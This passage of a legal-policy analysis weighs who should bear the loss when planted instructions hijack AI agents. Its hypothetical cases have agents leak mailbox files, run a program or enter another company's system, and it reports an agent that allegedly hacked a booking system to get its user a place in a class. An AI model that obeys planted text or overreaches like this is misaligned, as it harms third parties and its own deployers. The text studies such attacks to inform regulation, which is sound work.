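Article 10 could apply to Case C if the analyst knowingly had the agent copy the other company's records for her firm's use. The firm might then be liable if a manager had failed to supervise her.

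The table compares the attacker's position under each law. None of these offences applies to a deployer that knew nothing about the attack.

| Law | Case A: files leave a mailbox | Case B: program runs on a build server | Case C: third company's system entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, CFAA | Possible, if the attacker counts as the one who accessed the files | Strong, if he intended damage | Strong if the access is attributed to him, unless he used his own valid login |
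| England, Computer Misuse Act | Strong under section 1; weak under section 3, because copying impairs nothing | Strong under sections 1 and 3; recklessness about impairment is enough | Strong under section 1 if he had no right to the records; section 3 if the agent alters or deletes them |
| Germany, Criminal Code | Doubtful under § 202a, unless he defeated a filter or similar barrier | Strong under § 303a; probably also § 202a | Strong under § 202a if he used someone else's password; § 303a if the agent alters or deletes records |
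| Budapest Convention | Probably illegal access, but a country may require him to infringe security measures | Data interference, though a country may require serious harm; usually also illegal access | Illegal access; data interference if the agent alters or deletes records |
| EU Directive 2013/40 | Must be a crime only if he infringed a security measure and the case is not minor | Data interference, unless minor; usually also illegal access | Illegal access through a login he had no right to use, unless minor |

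## Whether deployers of agents should carry new duties of care

A deployer that knew nothing about an attack commits no hacking offence, and the economic loss rule may defeat a negligence claim against it. If nobody finds the attacker, the third company in Case C may bear the whole cost of a break-in that the firm could easily have prevented. Regulators already impose some security duties on companies that use or sell software. Members of the US Congress have proposed more, but most of these proposals target vendors.

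### The Federal Trade Commission's security cases

In 2003 the clothing company Guess settled with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, after a visitor to its website used SQL injection to read customers' credit card numbers. Khanna cites the settlement as a precedent. He argues that it gave developers the duty to defend against a common attack, and that developers who don't guard against planted instructions may be failing in a similar duty to their users.

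The case itself was narrower than that. The FTC accused Guess of falsely telling customers that it kept their data encrypted at all times. The agency first treated poor security as unlawful in itself in 2005, when it accused the retailer BJ's Wholesale Club of an unfair practice. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), which concerned a hotel group that hackers had broken into three times, a federal appeals court confirmed that the agency has this power. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and if its benefits don't outweigh that injury.

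This test fits Case A well, because customers whose details are in a company's mailbox cannot control what its AI assistant is permitted to do. In Case C, the injured consumers would be the third company's customers. They have no dealings with the firm, but the statute's protection is not limited to a company's own customers.

The FTC's powers would do little for the victims, however. Only the FTC can sue under its statute, and a first case usually ends with an order to improve security. The agency can generally fine only a company that has broken an earlier order or a specific rule, although some of the experts Johnson interviewed suggested that it could fine AI developers for their agents' break-ins. In 2018 another appeals court threw out an FTC order against the medical laboratory LabMD because the order demanded reasonable security without saying what that meant. An order about AI agents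 would therefore have to name specific precautions.

### Security duties in European law

Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to be resilient against outsiders who try to alter "their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities, a description that fits planted instructions. But that duty falls on the company that supplies the system, which the Act calls the provider. A deployer mainly has to follow the provider's instructions for use, monitor the system and keep logs. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that the Act does not require deployers to anticipate that someone may hijack their agents.

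A provider can still create such a duty indirectly. It must tell deployers about known circumstances that could affect the system's security, and deployers must take appropriate measures to use the system as instructed. If the provider instructs deployers not to let the agent read outside email while it has access to payroll files, a deployer that does so anyway breaks the law. This gives providers a reason to write long lists of warnings, whether or not customers can realistically follow them.

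In June 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Even then, the duties may not cover the agents in Cases A and C, because high-risk uses are in sensitive areas such as education and the courts. But as Gardhouse and colleagues explain, draft guidelines from May 2026 would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses, and a bare disclaimer would not be enough. An ordinary office assistant could therefore be high-risk if its provider also promotes it for sifting job applications.

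The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices more generally. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours. Their other duties apply from 11 December 2027 and include providing secure default settings and security updates, and bringing products to market without known exploitable vulnerabilities.

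That last requirement depends on the manufacturer's risk assessment, and a vulnerability counts as exploitable only if an attacker could use it in practice. Without those limits, a literal reading might keep every agent off the market, since no vendor can make a model ignore planted text every time. A vendor could argue that an agent with no way to send data out is safe enough even if it sometimes follows planted instructions. The Act imposes no comparable duty on deployers, and it may not cover an agent that the vendor offers purely as an online service.

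For the company in Case A, the most immediate European duty comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires organisations to protect personal data with security appropriate to the risk. In 2023, in a case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that security was inadequate, but that the organisation being sued must prove its security was appropriate. A customer whose details leak from the mailbox would therefore have an easier case in Europe than in most American courts. Neither the GDPR nor the new Product Liability Directive covers the business losses of the third company in Case C.

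In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have helped claimants prove that a defendant's fault caused what an AI system did. It has since withdrawn the proposal. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for liability rules after that year's incidents with AI agents.

### The Hawley-Murphy bill

None of the American bills had become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses unless a member introduces it again.

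The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would amend the CFAA. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, lists its provisions. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew or should have known that their agent was capable of hacking and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Operators, the bill's term for those who run an agent, would also face both. The US Attorney General and state attorneys general could take action against either group.

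It is unclear whether the senators have introduced the bill. Graham (2026) wrote on 1 October, in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, that they had. The next day, LaCasse wrote in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* only that they planned to.

Summaries of the bill also differ about what an operator has to know, and the firm's position in Case C depends on this. According to Mills's *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (2026), operators would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. Practically every deployer knows that it is running an agent, so the case would depend on whether the agent was reckless, an odd test to apply to software. In 葉's version, the operator must know that its agent will recklessly cause the harm, and hardly any deployer knows that. Hawley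 himself spoke of making users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

Reckless deployment is the most workable of these standards, because it concerns a person's decision. It would cover a manager who has read that agents like his obey planted text and still lets one log in anywhere, but not a firm whose agent obeyed planted text despite sensible precautions.

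In Case A, the bill would probably affect the vendor more than the deployer, since the deployer is the victim. The deployer might be able to sue the vendor over missing safeguards, but § 1030(g) currently excludes claims for negligent software design, so the bill would have to create an exception.

### Bills about products, developers and standards

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The attacker in Case C intended the break-in, but the developer did not, so the third company could probably sue the developer under the draft if "unintended" means unintended by the developer. Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would also make it easier for third parties to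 sue developers, according to Semafor's Nicholas Wu in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026).

The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products, settling the dispute over whether an agent is a product or a service. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, the bill would also let people bring product liability claims under federal law. The bill's text, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*, has separate sections on the liability of developers and deployers for harm to a "business or consumer".

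Under the bill, a deployer would be liable like a developer mainly if it had substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. The firm in Case C did neither, so the third company would have to bring its claim against the vendor. The bill also has a title on "unconscionable liability limitations", which might let the deployer in Case A challenge a contract that caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees.

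Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), introduced on 21 July 2026 and pending before the Senate Commerce Committee, is mainly about competition. It would require large online platforms to admit consumers' AI agents on the same terms as the consumers. In return, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains, companies that provide such agents would have to register with the FTC, keep auditable records, avoid foreseeable harm and act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. A provider certified by a recognised body would be presumed to comply.

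The Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) says in a summary that the June draft would protect businesses from "AI agent abuse or misuse". But the draft doesn't specify who bears the loss when planted instructions make a registered agent do something its user never authorized. It also doesn't deal with agents that control a user's browser, such as the one in Case C. Neither the deployer in Case A nor the firm in Case C would have a new duty unless it supplied agents to consumers.

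Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler have proposed a bill on standards. If a standard gives nobody a right to sue, claimants in Cases A and C could use it mainly as evidence of what a careful deployer would have done.

### Khanna's two reforms

Khanna proposes changes to both criminal and civil law. He would extend the CFAA's definition of "exceeds authorized access" to cover cases where someone compels an authorized system to act "outside the scope of the user's sanctioned objectives". He would also make deployers liable in negligence if they lack reasonable protections against planted instructions, and he wants stricter oversight of agents that can change data or run commands.

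The new definition would make it easier to convict the attacker in Case A, but its wording is risky. Under the statute, the person who exceeds authorized access is the person who enters the computer, and on the Ninth Circuit's view that may be the user. The amendment would therefore have to state that it applies to whoever compels the system. The definition also refers to the user's objectives, which could revive the purpose-based limits that the Supreme Court rejected in *Van Buren*. It would be safer to borrow England's wording and punish a person who causes a computer to perform a function in order to get unauthorized access.

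In Case C, the new definition would add nothing, because the firm's agent never had permission to enter the third company's system. The negligence duty matters more there, but Khanna's argument is about protecting an agent's users, and the third company is not a user. Congress or a state legislature would have to say that the duty extends to outsiders and covers financial loss.

| Proposal | Whose position changes in Case A | Whose position changes in Case C |
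|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | The vendor's, if the bill overrides the CFAA's bar on negligent-design claims | The vendor's; also the firm's, if reckless deployment is enough |
| SAFE AI Act and CLAIM Act drafts | The vendor's, towards customers whose details leaked | The vendor's, towards the third company |
| AI LEAD Act | The vendor's, including under its contract with the deployer | The vendor's; the firm's only if it modified or misused the agent |
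| AI AGENT Act | Nobody's, unless the agent serves consumers | Nobody's |
| Khanna's new definition | The attacker's | Nobody's |
| Khanna's negligence duty | The deployer's, towards people whose data it held | The firm's, if the duty extends to strangers |

### The argument for a duty on deployers

The case for a new duty has three premises:

1. Attackers are rarely caught, and those who are caught can rarely pay.
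2. Deployers choose what their agents can do, so they can prevent the harm most cheaply.
3. Ordinary negligence law is too uncertain to tell them what to do.

If all three are true, a legislature should require deployers to take reasonable precautions and should spell out at least some of them.

So far, nobody has publicly identified the intruder at Cline, and no one appears to have been prosecuted for planting instructions. This shows that victims will often go unpaid if they can sue only the attacker, but a deployer does not owe them compensation merely because it is easy to find and has money.

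The victim may also have been careless. In Case C, the third company let someone in with only a password. The attack would probably have failed if the company had also asked for a code from an employee's phone. Most American states reduce the damages in such cases. If the third company lost $2 million and a jury thought it 30% to blame, it would recover $1.4 million from the firm. The same rule could apply to a new duty on deployers, so that potential victims would still have a reason to protect themselves. The customers in Case A, by contrast, could not have done anything to stop the assistant from sending out their details.

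### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

The firm in Case C chose to let its agent log in to any website. Only the firm knew that a price comparison didn't require this access, and it could have changed the setting with almost no effort. Gardhouse and colleagues write that deployers have "perhaps the greatest ability to control AI agents in deployment", and they are concerned that the AI Act requires so little of deployers.

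The best objection comes from the same article, in its discussion of misuse by criminals. It argues that the companies that provide the underlying models have "far greater leverage", because they decide who gets new capabilities and can build in security measures. Suppose, using invented figures, that a vendor could spend $1 million once to block a route for stolen data, and that otherwise 5,000 customers would each have to spend $2,000 to block it themselves. The vendor's fix would save $9 million and also protect customers who had never heard of the problem.

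Gardhouse and colleagues also warn that software companies have sometimes shifted risk onto their customers, which works badly when customers have little practical control. A duty on deployers could encourage more of this if vendors responded by selling agents with every permission switched on and a warning to switch some off.

Vendors and deployers control different precautions. A vendor can change how the program displays images, as Microsoft could with EchoLeak, but it doesn't know which folders a particular company's assistant needs. It makes sense to hold each responsible for its own choices. This supports a duty on deployers that covers permissions, credentials and supervision, but not liability for a model's tendency to follow instructions from strangers, which deployers can't change.

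### Whether negligence law gives enough guidance

Lawyers today can give deployers only a vague answer about how much care to take. No American court appears to have ruled on planted instructions, states disagree about the duty to protect data, and published attack success rates depend heavily on the test. This uncertainty can lead some companies to take too little care because they expect to win any lawsuit, and others to take too much because they fear losing one.

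Defenders of the common law reply that courts have always worked out the details case by case. The law professor Paul Ohm told the Senate that this flexibility is the common law's "genius", though he also wants new legislation. Waiting also makes practical sense because attackers keep finding new wording for planted instructions, and a precaution that Congress wrote into a statute in 2026 might be useless by 2028.

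The reply is convincing about filters and models, which change every few months, but less convincing about an agent's permissions. The advice to give a program no more power than it needs is decades old, and it works however the attacker phrases the text. A legislature could require it now without guessing what future attacks will look like. Developing the law case by case is also unlikely to help the third company in Case C soon, because the economic loss rule may end such claims before a court considers what the firm should have done.

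### Over-deterrence and the danger to small deployers

Critics fear that liability will make companies give up useful technology. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the AI LEAD Act and another of Hawley's bills would set back American AI and the economy. Roll Call reports that Republican senators at the Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 worried about falling behind China.

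This objection is weaker against a duty of reasonable care than against stricter rules, since reasonable care only requires precautions that are worth their cost. But juries make mistakes, and a company that can't predict their verdicts may be too cautious. In favor of liability, Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) argues that it gives companies a financial reason to look for risks before anyone gets hurt.

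Small deployers are a more serious worry. A bank can pay someone to review its agent's permissions, but a plumber who uses an assistant to answer email probably can't. Axios also describes an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped another customer. A bill that covers everyone who operates an agent might hold someone like him responsible for a crime he never thought of. A legislature could avoid this by exempting individuals, or by letting small businesses meet their duty if they keep the vendor's secure default settings. An exemption based only on a company's size would be a mistake, because a three-person firm can run an agent that breaks into a hospital's computers.

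Criminal penalties for carelessness are harder to justify. According to Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*, a guilty mind is "the dividing line between innocent and wrongful conduct" in most criminal cases. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison if their products cause harm, according to 葉. Prison may be fair for an executive who knows his company's agent is inside someone else's system and leaves it there, but the CFAA may already cover him. Under the Hawley-Murphy bill, a developer could be guilty of a crime merely because it should have known what its agent could do. Leonard Bailey, the former Justice Department official, doubts that amending the CFAA for AI would help, since hacking laws are supposed to be neutral about technology.

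A civil duty of care can compensate victims and encourage precautions without treating a careless manager like someone who broke in on purpose. It also suits the evidence better, because planted instructions deceive the deployer too. A jury that hesitates to convict a deceived company may readily decide that it should pay for the damage.

### A negligence duty with minimum precautions

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares three ways of dealing with harm from AI agents. The stick is ordinary liability, the carrot is immunity for companies that take steps such as outside audits, and the net is a scheme that compensates victims regardless of fault. They differ most when a deployer has done everything right and an attack still succeeds. This will keep happening with planted instructions, because no defence against them is complete.

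If a negligence duty sets minimum precautions, a deployer that skips one is automatically in breach, and the claimant doesn't have to prove what reasonable care required. New York already regulates banks and insurers in a similar way, for instance by requiring multi-factor authentication. A short list could be enough for agents. An agent should use only passwords that its deployer issued and have access only to what its task requires, and the deployer should keep a record of what the agent read and did. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine already advises companies to keep an inventory of their agents' credentials, restrict their permissions and supervise them.

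The first item on that list would have prevented Case C. In Case A, limiting the assistant's access would have reduced the number of files it could send out, though perhaps not to zero. If a deployer has taken every reasonable precaution, including those listed, the victim still bears the loss.

### Strict liability

Under strict liability, the deployer pays for the harm its agent does, no matter how careful the deployer was. This changes who bears the loss when good security measures fail, and can affect whether a company uses an agent at all.

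In the invented example from the discussion of negligence, an approval step costing $100,000 a year reduced the expected loss from attacks to $40,000 a year. Suppose this loss falls entirely on outsiders, and the agent saves the deployer $130,000 a year before the cost of the approval step. The deployer gains $30,000 a year and outsiders lose $40,000, for a combined loss of $10,000. Under a negligence rule, the deployer will still use the agent, because it has taken reasonable care and owes outsiders nothing. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for their losses and would expect to lose $10,000 a year, so it would stop using the agent or find a safer way to use it.

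But strict liability can also discourage worthwhile agents. If the agent also brought customers $50,000 a year in benefits that they didn't pay for, using it would be worthwhile overall, but the deployer would expect to lose money. Strict liability would also make deployers pay for weaknesses in the model that only the vendor can fix, unless they could recover the money from the vendor. LaCasse reports that Ohm would impose strict liability on developers and deployers only for serious physical injury or death. That limit seems sensible, but it would not cover the stolen files in Case A or the copied customer records in Case C.

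### A safe harbour for following a standard

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it follows a recognised standard. Ohio has had one since 2018, which lets a business defend itself against certain data breach claims by showing that it followed a recognised cybersecurity framework, such as NIST's. The certificate in the AI AGENT Act is weaker because it creates only a presumption, which others can rebut with evidence that the provider fell short.

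Safe harbours give deployers certainty, and would help a small business most if it could comply by using a certified agent with the default settings. But if an attack succeeds despite the deployer's compliance, the victim bears the loss, even if the deployer knew of a cheap precaution that the standard left out. This risk is greater with AI agents than with most software because tests can go out of date within months, as the results for Claude Opus 5 did. It would be better to give compliant deployers a rebuttable presumption than complete immunity, and to have certificates expire after a few months.

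### Compulsory insurance

A right to sue is worth little if the firm in Case C has $50,000 in the bank and the third company has lost $2 million. Compulsory insurance addresses that problem, as it does for car accidents. An insurer may also demand precautions before it offers cover, or charge more for an agent that can run commands.

However, liability insurance pays only when the deployer is liable. Under a negligence rule, it pays nothing to the victim if the deployer took reasonable care. To compensate victims in such cases, a legislature would have to combine the insurance with strict liability or set up a no-fault fund that deployers pay into.

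Insurers would also find the risk hard to price. Car accidents are mostly independent, but one piece of planted text can work against many companies, and even different models, on the same day. An insurer that covered 10,000 users of the same agent might face thousands of claims at once, so it would probably charge high premiums or exclude such attacks. Making cover compulsory before insurers will sell it would in effect ban small companies from using agents.

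### Incident reporting

Reporting attacks would not compensate anyone, but it would show how often agents encounter planted instructions outside tests, which is the hardest number to find at present. Courts need that number to judge which precautions are reasonable, and insurers need it to set premiums. If a deployer reported an attack that got past good defences, others could block the same text before it reached their agents.

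Most current proposals concern AI developers. Warner's Secure AI Development Act would set up a voluntary reporting system, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. A House bill would require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve forensic records (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*). Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told senators that developers should have to disclose their incident logs to third parties.

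In all three cases, the deployer probably has the best evidence, including the email or page that its agent read. It also has a reason to keep quiet, since a report could help someone sue it. American aviation partly solves this problem by letting pilots usually avoid a penalty if they promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA. A similar rule could protect deployers from fines for what they report, while still letting victims obtain the underlying logs and sue for their losses.
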